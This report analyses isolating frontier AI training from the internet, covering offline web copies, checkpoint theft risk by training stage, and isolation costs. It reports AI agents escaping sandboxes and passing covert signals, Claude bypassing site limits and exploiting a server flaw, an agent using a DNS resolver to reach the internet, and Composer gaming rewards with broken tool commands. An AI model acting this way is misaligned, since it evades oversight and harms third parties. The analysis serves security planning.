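OpenAI's arrangement keeps some outside links, which staff need to run and monitor the work, so it is not an air gap. A stored copy of the web removes the model's ordinary reason to contact the internet, but someone who broke into the facility might still send out weights through one of the remaining links. In principle, a developer could run its own measurement, logging and identity systems inside the boundary, with staff there to read the results, as an air-gapped site would require.

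OpenAI used hundreds of billions of tokens to have its strongest models attack the new setup. Some combined several software flaws to escape their virtual machines, and others found ways to pass signals between tasks that were supposed to be separate. A task with few permissions could use these signals to get help from one with more, though the signals don't reach the internet by themselves. OpenAI sent fixes to the open-source projects it uses, including the Linux kernel, and added monitoring for hidden signals. Constantin reports that the agents found no easy way out that the monitors would miss, though OpenAI expects future models to find flaws it doesn't know about.

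Storing a copy of the web may not cost OpenAI much extra. The company already offers customers with strict data rules a version of ChatGPT that searches pages OpenAI has indexed and cached, according to its *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces*. If training can use the same collection, OpenAI would be paying for most of the collecting and updating anyway. A smaller developer without a search product would have to build or buy a collection.

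### Anthropic's change and other laboratories

Anthropic cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations on 9 October 2026. An evaluation measures what a model can do and leaves its weights unchanged, so outsiders can't infer from this decision whether Anthropic's training is offline.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) links unintended actions by its model Claude to the decision to cut live access. Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website, used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid the limits of its page-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world effects. Southern (2026) makes the same link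 in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

A model could take the same kinds of action during RL, where it may make many more attempts than in an evaluation. RL could also make these actions more frequent, since it would reinforce submitting a real form whenever that helped the model complete its task.

Other laboratories have published more about methods than about rules. Microsoft's work on *Echoverse* shows that the company can train agents on imitation sites, but it doesn't commit Microsoft to keeping its frontier training offline. DeepSeek's sandboxes may reach outside networks. Kourabi and Patel note that Google doesn't need imitations of Sheets, Docs, Drive and Maps because it already owns them. Google might be able to run private copies for training, although software built for its own data centres may be hard to separate from the services around it.

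### What an offline copy leaves out

The lack of current information is probably the smallest loss when stored pages replace the live web. An agent trained on last year's pages can use current ones after release, because the useful skill is finding and comparing information. A developer can also keep several dated versions of a page and train the agent to notice which is newer. But the agent can't use stored pages to practise following an event as it unfolds unless staff save pages repeatedly during a real event and replay them in order.

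Rare pages are a bigger problem. A collection built from popular pages tends to leave out local records, old forum posts and small organisations' sites, which difficult research questions often depend on. The developer can add pages for the tasks it has planned, but the agent gets less practice at searching in places nobody anticipated. Some material is also hard to collect. Kourabi and Patel report that Google has reduced how quickly outsiders can copy data from products such as Gmail, which makes those products harder to imitate.

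Actions on live sites are the hardest to replace. A real site may change its layout, ask for a code sent by text message, or show different prices to different visitors. It may also refuse to serve agents, as Amazon has done with ChatGPT's. Builders can include any of these obstacles in an imitation once they know about them. Tasks that depend on how other people respond, such as negotiating with a seller, need a model or human staff inside the boundary to play the other person.

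A developer can therefore build a workable replacement for most of what agents do online. How much ability the finished model loses is still unknown, because the most direct measurement, in *ProMMSearchAgent*, comes from a short run. OpenAI could compare its models from before and after October 2026, but it would learn little about the effect of the stored web because the models will differ in many other ways.

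Moving evaluations offline makes the loss harder to detect. An agent may do well on stored pages because it trained on similar ones, and the developer would learn about its weaknesses on real sites only from customers. The developer could find them earlier by running a small set of supervised tests of the finished model on the live web, with a person approving every form submission and purchase. Those tests would have to take place outside the air gap, when the developer was about to move the weights to connected serving machines anyway.

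## Whether there is still a final stage to isolate

A developer that wants to isolate only the end of training has to decide when the end begins, even if every package and web page the run needs is already inside the isolation boundary. This was easy in 2022, because one short RL stage followed fine-tuning. Developers now repeat stages, run them side by side or keep training after release. In each case, the value of isolating the supposed last stage depends on how good the checkpoints on connected machines already are when it starts.

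### Six rounds for Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of post-training, each combining supervised fine-tuning with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Meta chose DPO over online RL because it took less compute and worked better. Llama 3 is therefore an early example of repeated post-training, though not of repeated RL.

Meta used the models from each round to produce data for the next. For every prompt, it typically generated 10 to 30 answers with the best checkpoint from the previous round, or with the best one for a particular skill, and kept the answer that a reward model scored highest. After each round, human annotators also talked to several of the new models. An annotator compared answers from two models, rated how much better the preferred answer was, and could then edit it.

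Meta also split off a code expert from the main pre-training run. It trained this model on another trillion tokens, more than 85 per cent of them code, and then used it to write coding answers for the main model.

The best checkpoints from the fifth round were good enough by the sixth to write training answers for the finished model, so they probably had most of its ability. They had to run on machines that could exchange text with annotators. Isolating only the sixth round would have left those checkpoints and the code expert outside the isolated environment. This did not matter to Meta because it published Llama 3's weights, but it would matter to a company that trained a secret model the same way.

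### Alternating fine-tuning and RL

DeepSeek trained R1 by fine-tuning it on a small set of examples, applying RL for reasoning, fine-tuning it again on broader data, and finishing with a second RL stage. It named the three intermediate checkpoints Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3. *DeepSeek-R1* gives scores for all of them, so readers can see what each stage added.

| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
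|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths), % | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), % | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair), % | 43.2 | 39.6 | 44.6 | 45.6 | 49.2 |
| Codeforces (competitive programming), rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred answers), % | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

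If DeepSeek had isolated only the second RL stage, a thief could have taken Dev3, the checkpoint from before that stage, from a connected machine. Dev3 achieved 98 per cent of R1's score in maths, over 99 per cent in science and 93 per cent in software repair. DeepSeek describes the second stage's gains in code and maths as marginal, although the Codeforces rating rose by 283 points. The biggest improvement was in how much people would like the answers. DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because the model began to exploit the reward model when trained on them for longer.

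A boundary at that point would have protected a large part of R1's appeal to customers but much less of its reasoning ability. R1-Zero is an even harder case, because no plausible definition of R1's last stage would have put it behind the boundary. It outscored the finished model in science, although its answers were hard to read and mixed languages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that DeepSeek then used filtered samples from R1-Zero for R1's first fine-tuning stage.

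The textbook also notes that Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B followed much the same recipe. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, describes the process at the frontier as a loop in which each stage produces material for the next.

A newer Chinese model, GLM-5, does have a stage that its developers call final. *GLM-5* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning, then separate RL stages for reasoning, agent tasks and general conversation, then a last stage of on-policy distillation. In on-policy distillation, a student model makes its own attempt at a task and a teacher model scores every token in it:

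advantage of a token = ln(teacher's probability ÷ student's probability)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gave it 0.3, the advantage is about +0.69 and the update makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.1 and the student gave it 0.4, the advantage is about −1.39 and the update makes the token less likely. The student needs only one attempt per task, because the advantage no longer comes from comparing several attempts.

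GLM-5's last stage would be easy to mark off and isolate. But it is meant to recover skills that the model partly lost from stage to stage, and its teachers are the final checkpoints of earlier stages. Those checkpoints already have the skills before the last stage begins.

### Specialists that become one model

DeepSeek built V3.2 from the outputs of separately trained specialists. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that the specialists covered six areas and all started from the same base checkpoint. The combined model was only marginally worse than the specialists, and thousands more RL steps effectively closed the gap.

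Before those steps began, DeepSeek had checkpoints that were each close to the final model in their own area. A thief who wanted an AI that could program would need to steal only the agentic coding specialist.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a version of this method that replaces the RL stage for the combined model with on-policy distillation from more than ten teachers. DeepSeek keeps all the teachers' weights in central storage, and machines load them when needed. The larger V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters, so ten teachers of that size would take up 16 terabytes at one byte per parameter. Central storage gives a defender fewer places to guard, but an intruder who reached it could choose among all the specialist teachers.

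Distillation can be simpler to isolate than RL. *Motif 3* (2026) describes merging seven specialist models with the environments' scoring turned off, since the teachers supply the whole training signal. The student may still need sandboxes to attempt agent tasks, but an intruder can't corrupt the reward by tampering with the tests. A developer could run this stage at a fairly small secure site.

A boundary around the merger alone would protect the single model that has all of the specialists' skills. Having those skills in one model might be important for a long cyberattack that needs coding, research and planning. However, a thief could run several stolen specialists and pass work between them, or merge them using the published methods.

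The specialists may also be more dangerous than the finished model in one respect. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes training an agentic expert for reasoning and tool use and a separate alignment expert for helpfulness, safety and conversation, then testing each independently before merging them. Someone who stole the agentic expert before the merger would get the tool skills, presumably with much less of the safety training.

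*Branch and Consolidate* (2026) describes merging several teachers this way as now common in reports on frontier models, and gives the example of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which learns from an earlier checkpoint of itself in areas that no specialist covers. A developer using this method can't delete old checkpoints as soon as a stage ends, and so loses a simple way to limit what a thief could steal.

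### A new checkpoint every five hours

Cursor trains its coding model on what customers do with it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people using the current checkpoint, turns their reactions into rewards and computes new weights. It then tests the new checkpoint for regressions and deploys it if the results are good.

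Cursor does this because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, says that models can sometimes tell that they are in an artificial environment, and then try tricks to get a better reward. Composer also cheated in live use. It learned to send deliberately broken tool commands on tasks it expected to fail, because Cursor was throwing away examples with broken commands instead of penalising them.

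With updates this frequent, almost every recent checkpoint has nearly all of the current model's ability. In a test of Composer 1.5 against an earlier version, the improved model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent. These gains matter to a business but would make little difference to someone stealing the model. The checkpoints are also on machines that serve customers, so there is no period when the best version exists only at a training site.

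An air gap would break this cycle. Sending out new weights for a one-terabyte model every five hours takes about 56 megabytes per second, roughly 1,750 times the outbound bandwidth limit at which copying the model would take a year. Importing the user data needs less bandwidth, since a billion tokens is about 4 gigabytes, but staff could read almost none of it in five hours. Couriers could carry data in and weights out once a week, but the training data would then come from an outdated model, which Jackson and colleagues want to avoid because it makes learning harder and raises the risk of over-optimising.

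Cursor is also unusual in starting from a public model. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 started from the open weights of Kimi K2.5. Anyone can download that pre-trained checkpoint, so Cursor can protect only what its own later training added.

### What passes from one round to the next

These methods move several kinds of material between released models, users and the next training run.

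| Material | Documented use | What would cross the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators' ratings and edits | Llama 3, after each round | Model answers go out and ratings come in |
| Users' prompts | R1's helpfulness reward model, partly from people who agreed to share them | Prompts come in |
| Users' reactions | Composer, in every five-hour cycle | Reactions come in and new weights go out |
| An older model's results | GLM-4.7, which helped to select hard problems for GLM-5 | Selected problems come in |
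| Competitors' models | GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which showed that those problems were solvable | Problems go out to the competitors, and their answers come back |
| Tasks built by an earlier version | DeepSeek-V3.2's coding and search tasks | Tasks come in |

The last row shows how a nearly finished model can be used for work that needs internet access. DeepSeek used V3.2 to install software for coding tasks and to write search questions after exploring a topic with search tools. It also ran RL with V3.2 on its artificial agent tasks and kept only those the model solved at least once in 100 attempts. A version of the model therefore had to be good enough for this work before the final checkpoint existed. An isolated developer could give the jobs that need the internet to an older model, if that model was capable enough.

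If the developer never reused anything from a run, it could import everything once, before training. With repeated rounds, material has to cross the isolation boundary each time people rate answers, an older model prepares new tasks, or the developer deploys a new version. Outgoing material needs the most care because it includes the model's answers and, at each release, the model itself.

User data increases the traffic, but developers can sometimes train a capable model without it. DeepSeek extracted some of the prompts for V3.2's agent tasks from internet sources and generated the rest, taking none from actual user conversations. A developer that works this way can limit most imports to a few large batches and send weights out only when it releases a model.

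### When one run starts before the last one ends

Frequent releases also affect how long the secure site is in use. If each model needs eight weeks of RL and the developer releases one every six weeks, the average number of runs in progress is:

8 weeks of RL ÷ 6 weeks between releases ≈ 1.33

| Run | RL | Release |
|---|---|---|
| A | Weeks 1–8 | End of week 8 |
| B | Weeks 7–14 | End of week 14 |
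| C | Weeks 13–20 | End of week 20 |

Runs A and B overlap in weeks 7 and 8, and B and C in weeks 13 and 14. The site is never empty. In every six-week cycle, it has one run for four weeks and two runs for the other two weeks, when it needs enough chips for both. If each model also stays inside for two weeks of testing before release, the average number of models inside rises to 1.67.

If the site held only the last two weeks of each run, the average number of runs there would fall to 0.33, and the site would be empty two-thirds of the time. A fast release schedule therefore doesn't rule out isolating a small last stage, although a shorter stage leaves a better checkpoint outside the site.

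Whether there is still a final stage to isolate depends heavily on what the site has to train, as Anthropic's releases in 2026 show. The company gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced the next version on 9 June, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) followed in September. Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November. On average, releases in this line of models were just over ten weeks apart.

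But Anthropic also released other models, including Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, about six and a half weeks after Fable 5 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5, its fourth model in two months*).

| Release schedule | Average interval | Runs in progress, with eight weeks of RL each |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | 6 weeks | 1.33 |
| Anthropic's Mythos line, April to November | 10.3 weeks | 0.78 |
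| Anthropic's four models in two months | 2.2 weeks | 3.7 |

A site for the Mythos line alone would have been empty about a fifth of the time if the releases had been evenly spaced. A site for every model would have needed room for almost four runs at once during the busiest two months, though that figure would overstate the load for the whole year. Both estimates are based on an assumed run length of eight weeks, since Anthropic has not published how long its RL runs last. Release dates also don't show when a run started or whether two models shared part of their training.

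### A boundary set by rule

Developers still stop and choose a version to release. A release candidate is a frozen checkpoint that the developer tests and may approve for use. Even Cursor tests each five-hour checkpoint before customers get it. A company can therefore still write a rule about when isolation begins, even if its training stages are blurred.

OpenAI already ties several rules to a model's progress. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it has no plans to deploy the model.

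Such rules have traditionally applied mainly at release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk assessments to models available to customers and, in some cases, to models available only to staff. The company has since put more emphasis on the period before release. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI considers its original framework, mostly written in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously. Amelia Glaese, a vice-president of research, said that OpenAI now has requirements for safe development that vary with the risk. By November, OpenAI was describing sandboxes for models in research, then alignment tests and close monitoring for models in internal use.

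A similar rule could define when a model moves behind an air gap. Its value would depend heavily on the starting point.

| When isolation begins | What the boundary protects | What it leaves outside |
|---|---|---|
| When the developer freezes a release candidate | The finished weights during testing and approval | Every earlier checkpoint, including any saved a few hours before |
| At the final safety training | The finished combination of skills and safety training | A checkpoint with nearly all the skills and less safety training |
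| When the developer merges specialists | A single model with all their skills | Specialists that are nearly as good in their own areas |
| At the last RL stage | Whatever that stage adds, which for R1 was mainly more appealing answers and better competitive programming | Checkpoints such as Dev3 |
| When tests show that the model has crossed a capability threshold | That checkpoint and all later ones | Checkpoints just below the threshold, and any that crossed it before a test |
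| At the first RL step | Everything that RL adds, including the specialists | The pre-trained checkpoint |

The second row reflects a common way to organise training. *ACLArena* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a model passes through stages for different skills and then a final safety stage before deployment. The last stage is clear, but it is a poor place to begin protecting the model from theft, because the version left exposed would be the one without that safety training, which would be easier to misuse.

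A rule based on the release candidate is the simplest to enforce, and it helps against tampering. Staff can record the candidate's checksum when testing starts and confirm that the developer deploys the same file. The rule does little against theft, because the developer usually doesn't know which checkpoint will be the candidate until most of the training is over. By then, very similar checkpoints may be on connected machines.

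Approving a model for public release can also be a decision about its safeguards instead of its weights. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable is available to everyone, while Mythos is for approved users in fields such as cybersecurity. Anthropic's access rules would not bind a thief who stole the shared weights, so a boundary that covered only Mythos would make little sense.

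The capability rule follows the danger more closely than the others, but it needs frequent tests. If a developer tests once a week and a model crosses the threshold the day after a test, the checkpoint could stay on connected machines for six days. The developer could allow for this by setting the isolation threshold well below the dangerous level, but a large enough margin would put most or all of RL in isolation. Any earlier boundary also has to cover related checkpoints, because if the main model is isolated but its coding specialist is not, a thief can take the specialist.

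### Continual learning is still something else

In the strict sense of continual learning, a model keeps updating its weights as new data arrives, with no planned end, and retains what it learned earlier. A company that releases a model every six weeks is not necessarily doing this, because frequent releases are usually separate versions whose weights stay fixed while people use them.

Continual learning has practical uses in narrower systems. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, reports tests on five years of Bosch data covering 25 product configurations. The prediction model had to learn new configurations without getting worse at older ones still in operation. Keeping all the old sensor data would often be impractical. Continual learning reduced cost-related measures by more than 40 per cent compared with the alternatives. Some commercial software also offers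 continual learning. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) describes a new MVTec feature that adapts image-recognition models to changes on a production line.

Among the language models described here, Composer comes closest to meeting the strict definition, but doesn't fully meet it because Cursor updates it in batches and tests a fixed checkpoint before each deployment. Cursor had already used frequent online updates for Tab, a smaller model that suggests code as people type and handles more than 400 million requests a day. In its account of Tab, Cursor called this approach unusual and said most other providers update their models only with a named release every few months.

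Language models can lose old skills while learning new ones. GLM-5's final distillation stage is meant to repair this loss, and DeepSeek trained V3.2 on reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences together partly to avoid it. Both methods still end with a fixed checkpoint.

If a frontier developer adopted continual learning in the strict sense, it would have no finished version to freeze and approve. The copies serving customers would have to keep receiving new weights or compute the updates themselves, so the developer could no longer isolate training without also isolating the service.

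## What isolation costs in delay, compute and research output

An earlier boundary protects more of a model, but it puts more people and machines under awkward rules for longer. Slower research is the hardest of the four cost terms to estimate. The other three are the fixed cost of the boundary, protecting the hardware and checking imports. The best public evidence comes from 2026, when OpenAI tightened isolation partway through training.

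### Two pauses in ten weeks

According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. It then stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any job that could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI restored a more limited way to execute code fairly quickly, then reviewed each job to decide whether it could resume.

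On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had also paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold, with no start date. Many jobs involving Astra, an upcoming model that OpenAI thought might have critical hacking abilities, were on hold until staff moved them to more secure environments, starting with safety and alignment work. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) had reported earlier that month that the pause in Astra's development could delay its release.

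Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and product work continued during the pause. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI also shifted resources towards safety, so the length of the pause doesn't reflect everything the company gave up.

The second pause followed a smaller escape. On 20 September, an agent working on a search task found that it could still reach a DNS resolver, a service that turns website names into numerical addresses. It used the resolver to send questions to a public chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the job took about another two and a half hours. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October.

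This pause was three days shorter than the first but broader. Kahn quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that all inference for the most capable models had stopped. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that internal use resumed along with RL, so staff who relied on these models for work presumably went without them for 11 days.

By November, OpenAI had added a central "Control Room" for stopping jobs, alongside its sandboxes, virtual machines and network limits. It acts on the machines that run the model, so researchers don't have to build a stop function into each of their programs. But if the Control Room breaks down, frontier research jobs lose their model output, which can delay research.

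OpenAI avoids some of the drawbacks of isolation by letting employees use a model outside the isolated environment once it has passed alignment and monitoring tests. 日本時事新聞 reports that such a model can access the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. An air gap around the whole laboratory would remove the internet access and make the model less useful to staff.

### Putting a price on the lost days

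The two pauses add up to about 25 days. OpenAI has not said how much they cost, but for scale, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

$10 billion ÷ 92 days ≈ $109 million a day

If a company of that size had to stop a tenth of its computing for 25 days, the idle chips would cost about $270 million. The real loss could be smaller if the company used the chips for other work, or much larger if a late release lost it customers. According to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic's spending has been quadrupling each year and OpenAI's tripling. At those rates, the same 25 days would cost three or four times as much a year later.

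Both pauses followed escapes, so they show the disruption caused by adding isolation late. A developer that had built the same controls beforehand would still have had to do the engineering but might have avoided the sudden stops. In August, Anthropic argued that its guardrails already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two months later, the company cut live internet access for its evaluations after finding unintended actions by Claude.

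Hardening also continues after training resumes. KSL notes that on 22 October, three weeks after OpenAI restarted RL, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal systems.

### Which costs belong to isolation

OpenAI changed its isolation, monitoring and alignment checks at the same time, and its announcements only partly separate them.

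| Cost | Main reason | Published size |
|---|---|---|
| First RL pause | Isolation and monitoring together | Two weeks |
| Largest RL run held back | Mostly evidence of alignment, also testing the safeguards | No end date given in August |
| Jobs stopped until staff moved them | Mostly isolation | "A significant number" |
| New monitoring system | Monitoring | About 20 per cent of the inference compute it covers |
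| Second pause | Isolation | 11 days |
| Safety documentation before a run continues | Alignment and general safety | None |

The second pause is the clearest case of delay caused by isolation, because OpenAI stopped training to close a gap in its network restrictions and test the repair. The first pause is harder to classify. OpenAI both strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring, and did not announce how long each took. The largest run is harder still to classify, because OpenAI also wanted to see how smaller models behaved before going ahead. Better isolation alone might not have been enough for the run to proceed.

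Monitoring is the only item with a published compute figure. In its first layer, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI will not bill customers for the monitoring.

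The 20 per cent applies to inference, so the effect on a whole RL run depends on how much of the run consists of rollouts. If rollouts take 70 per cent of the chip time and OpenAI monitors all of them:

0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14

Monitoring would then add 14 per cent to the cost of the run, or about $78 million for a $560 million run. If rollouts made up 50 or 90 per cent of the run, it would add 10 or 18 per cent. OpenAI warned that the overhead varies a lot between workloads. The estimate also dates from August, before the company extended monitoring to all frontier inference in its research.

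False alarms add delay. When the system reports a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If one alarm a week took six hours to resolve, an eight-week run would lose 48 hours, or 3.6 per cent of its time.

An air-gapped developer would probably keep paying for monitoring, since monitoring caught the hole in OpenAI's isolation in September. The cost of monitoring therefore makes little difference to the choice between a small isolated site and a large one, though the developer may want closer monitoring of whatever it leaves connected.

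OpenAI has called for structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues. The delay this adds is separate from any delay caused by isolation, because a fully air-gapped laboratory that adopted the rule would have to write the same documents.

### What final runs leave out

How much of a laboratory has to work under these restrictions depends on what share of its research computing goes to final runs. Denain and Wu estimated that share for three companies.

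| Company | Period of spending | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, developer of the GLM models | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Spending for the two Chinese companies comes from the documents they filed before their stock market listings in January 2026. The OpenAI figure comes from an earlier Epoch AI estimate. Since companies pay for the research behind a model months before its release, Denain and Wu matched each spending period with models released one quarter later. They then estimated the cost of each final run:

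cost = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × utilisation) × price per GPU-hour

The estimated cost of a pre-training run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP on H800 chips depends heavily on the assumed utilisation and GPU price. The run costs about $1.2 million at 35 per cent utilisation and $1.50 per GPU-hour, but about $5.6 million at 15 per cent and $3. Both pairs of values are within the range that Denain and Wu considered plausible, so they ran 50,000 simulations with different values to find the likely range of costs.

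The estimate of MiniMax's share also depends heavily on its Hailuo video models, about which the company published little. Without their training costs, it falls to 12.2 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval from 6.4 to 23.5. That is a low estimate, because the total still includes whatever MiniMax spent on Hailuo research.

These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the arithmetic, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. But spending is the more useful measure for planning a secure site because it roughly tracks how many chips are in use and for how long.

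On one reading, the figures strongly support isolating only the end of training. Isolating every final run would have covered about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. "Final run" includes both pre-training and post-training, so isolating only the last stage would have covered even less. The share may be different now, since RL has grown a great deal since 2024.

However, isolating only the final runs may not be enough. The other nine-tenths of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data production and models that OpenAI never released. Some of this work probably used weights almost as good as those of the finished model. If a tenth of it did, those jobs would have taken up about 9 per cent of OpenAI's research computing, nearly as much as the final runs. A developer that wanted to protect both would need a site about twice as large as one for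 the final runs alone.

Research methods would also stay exposed. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns what works could repeat the result for a fraction of the original cost. In OpenAI's case, the final runs cost about $500 million and the rest about $4.5 billion.

### Buildings take longer than software

OpenAI had all frontier RL running offline about ten weeks after it discovered the attack on Hugging Face. It could move that fast because it was changing software and network rules in its existing buildings. The SL5 Task Force, the group behind the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, is planning for walls, shielding and new chips, and expects to need until 2028 or 2029.

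The group, founded in March 2025, wants laboratories to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to, but does not ask them to adopt it now. The six-month target is only realistic if the slow parts, such as buildings, chips and the vetting of custodians, are ready beforehand.

Even six months is long enough for a developer that releases a model every ten weeks to finish two or three more between deciding to isolate and completing the move. The developer would probably have to choose between pausing those models and continuing to train them with weaker protection.

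The first sites may also open too late for the standard's main purpose, which is to protect a laboratory that is close to automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. If it does, and the first sites open in 2029, OpenAI would go a year without them at the stage when the standard is meant to protect it.

A developer can reduce the cost by specifying which threats it wants to guard against. Different building rules in the draft apply depending on whether the developer is worried only about theft of weights and keys or also about sabotage, escaping models and stolen methods. A site meant only to stop weight theft might need less construction, but converting it later to protect research methods could be expensive.

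### Pricing three designs

Suppose a laboratory spends $5 billion a year on research computing, as OpenAI did in 2024, and releases five models a year. Suppose also that final runs take 10 per cent of that spending, and that RL accounts for half the cost of each final run and lasts eight weeks. RL for each model then costs $50 million, or $6.25 million a week. The laboratory can isolate the last two weeks of each RL run, all RL including experiments, or all of its research. In every case, customers use the released models on connected machines.

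The first design needs the fewest chips, but its site, which is big enough for one RL run, costs $325 million a year and is used for only ten weeks under this schedule. The second design covers $1.5 billion of computing, assuming RL experiments cost five times as much as the final RL runs. The third covers the full $5 billion. Experiments keep the chips busy in the two larger designs.

The other numbers are assumptions. Protection adds 10 per cent to the cost of the hardware. Work behind the boundary goes 20 per cent slower, and a week's delay to one model costs $50 million, so each week of isolation costs $10 million. Each model spends two weeks isolated under the first design, eight under the second, and 20 under the third, which also covers the research leading up to RL. Moving a model and its environments into the last-stage site delays each release by another week.

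| Annual cost, millions of dollars | Last stage only | All RL | Whole laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction and other fixed costs, spread over several years | 50 | 200 | 500 |
| Protected hardware, including idle chips | 295 | 150 | 500 |
| Imports and screening | 20 | 100 | 200 |
| Slower research, including moves | 350 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Total | 715 | 850 | 2,200 |

Isolating only the last stage is the cheapest option, but it still costs 84 per cent as much as isolating all RL while covering only about 4 per cent as much computing. Nearly three-quarters of its cost comes from idle chips and the five moves each year.

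If each of those moves delays a release by more than about a week and a half, the ranking changes and isolating all RL becomes less burdensome. OpenAI's experience suggests that delays this long are possible, since many Astra jobs were still waiting to move four weeks after the discovery of the Hugging Face attack. That was an emergency, though, and a developer that kept a tested copy of its training system at the secure site could probably move a model much faster.

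The slowdown from working in isolation matters just as much. With one-week moves, isolating all RL and isolating only the last stage cost the same if isolated work is 11 per cent slower. If it is only 5 per cent slower, isolating all RL costs $550 million and isolating the last stage costs $640 million. At 40 per cent, they cost $1.25 billion and $815 million.

Idle chips affect the ranking less. If the developer found other isolated work for them, such as testing the previous model, the last-stage design's cost would fall to about $450 million and its advantage would grow. The developer could also wipe the machines and reconnect them between runs, but would then have to inspect them every time it isolated them again.

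Isolating the whole laboratory is the most expensive option under all of these variations. The assumed fixed cost may be too low, as Nevo expected full-scale secure data centres to cost tens of billions of dollars, although much of that would presumably pay for buildings and equipment that a laboratory needs anyway. The advantage of isolating the whole laboratory is that researchers' code doesn't have to cross an outer boundary to reach the training machines. If such crossings delayed each model by more than five weeks under the all-RL design, this option would be cheaper. With two code changes a week over an eight-week run, each change would have to be delayed by about two and a half days to reach that threshold. Careful human review could easily take that long, but automated testing probably wouldn't.

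### Working on a disconnected network

A good measurement of the slowdown would do more than anything else to settle this comparison. Governments have run disconnected networks for decades, but public evidence on how much these networks slow people down is mostly descriptive. *AI security for air-gapped networks*, from F5, which sells networking and security products, explains that most AI security tools rely on a connection to check licences, update their rules and receive information about new attacks. Without those updates, the tools gradually get worse at recognising threats.

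F5 also describes government agencies that run both connected and disconnected systems. Staff need separate tools and procedures for each, which leads to configuration mistakes and interruptions. F5 has a product to sell and gives no figures for lost time, but the problem is plausible and would apply to a laboratory that isolated only part of its training. Its engineers would have to maintain one training system inside the boundary and another outside, and keep the two similar enough for a model to move between them.

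The licensing problems probably matter less to a frontier developer, which writes much of its own training software and is a large enough customer to demand versions that work offline. Frequent change is a bigger problem. An agency may run the same approved program for years, while researchers constantly revise environments, scorers and training code. A two-day review is a minor nuisance for an annual update but a serious obstacle to a change that a researcher wants to try the same day.

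AI could reduce the loss. Engineers without web access used to rely on manuals and colleagues, but in an isolated laboratory they could ask a frontier model, which could also write the code and run the tests. This helps most when the whole laboratory is isolated, because researchers and their best models are then in the same place. At a small site used only for the last stage of training, the strongest model available may be the one being trained, which has not finished its safety tests.

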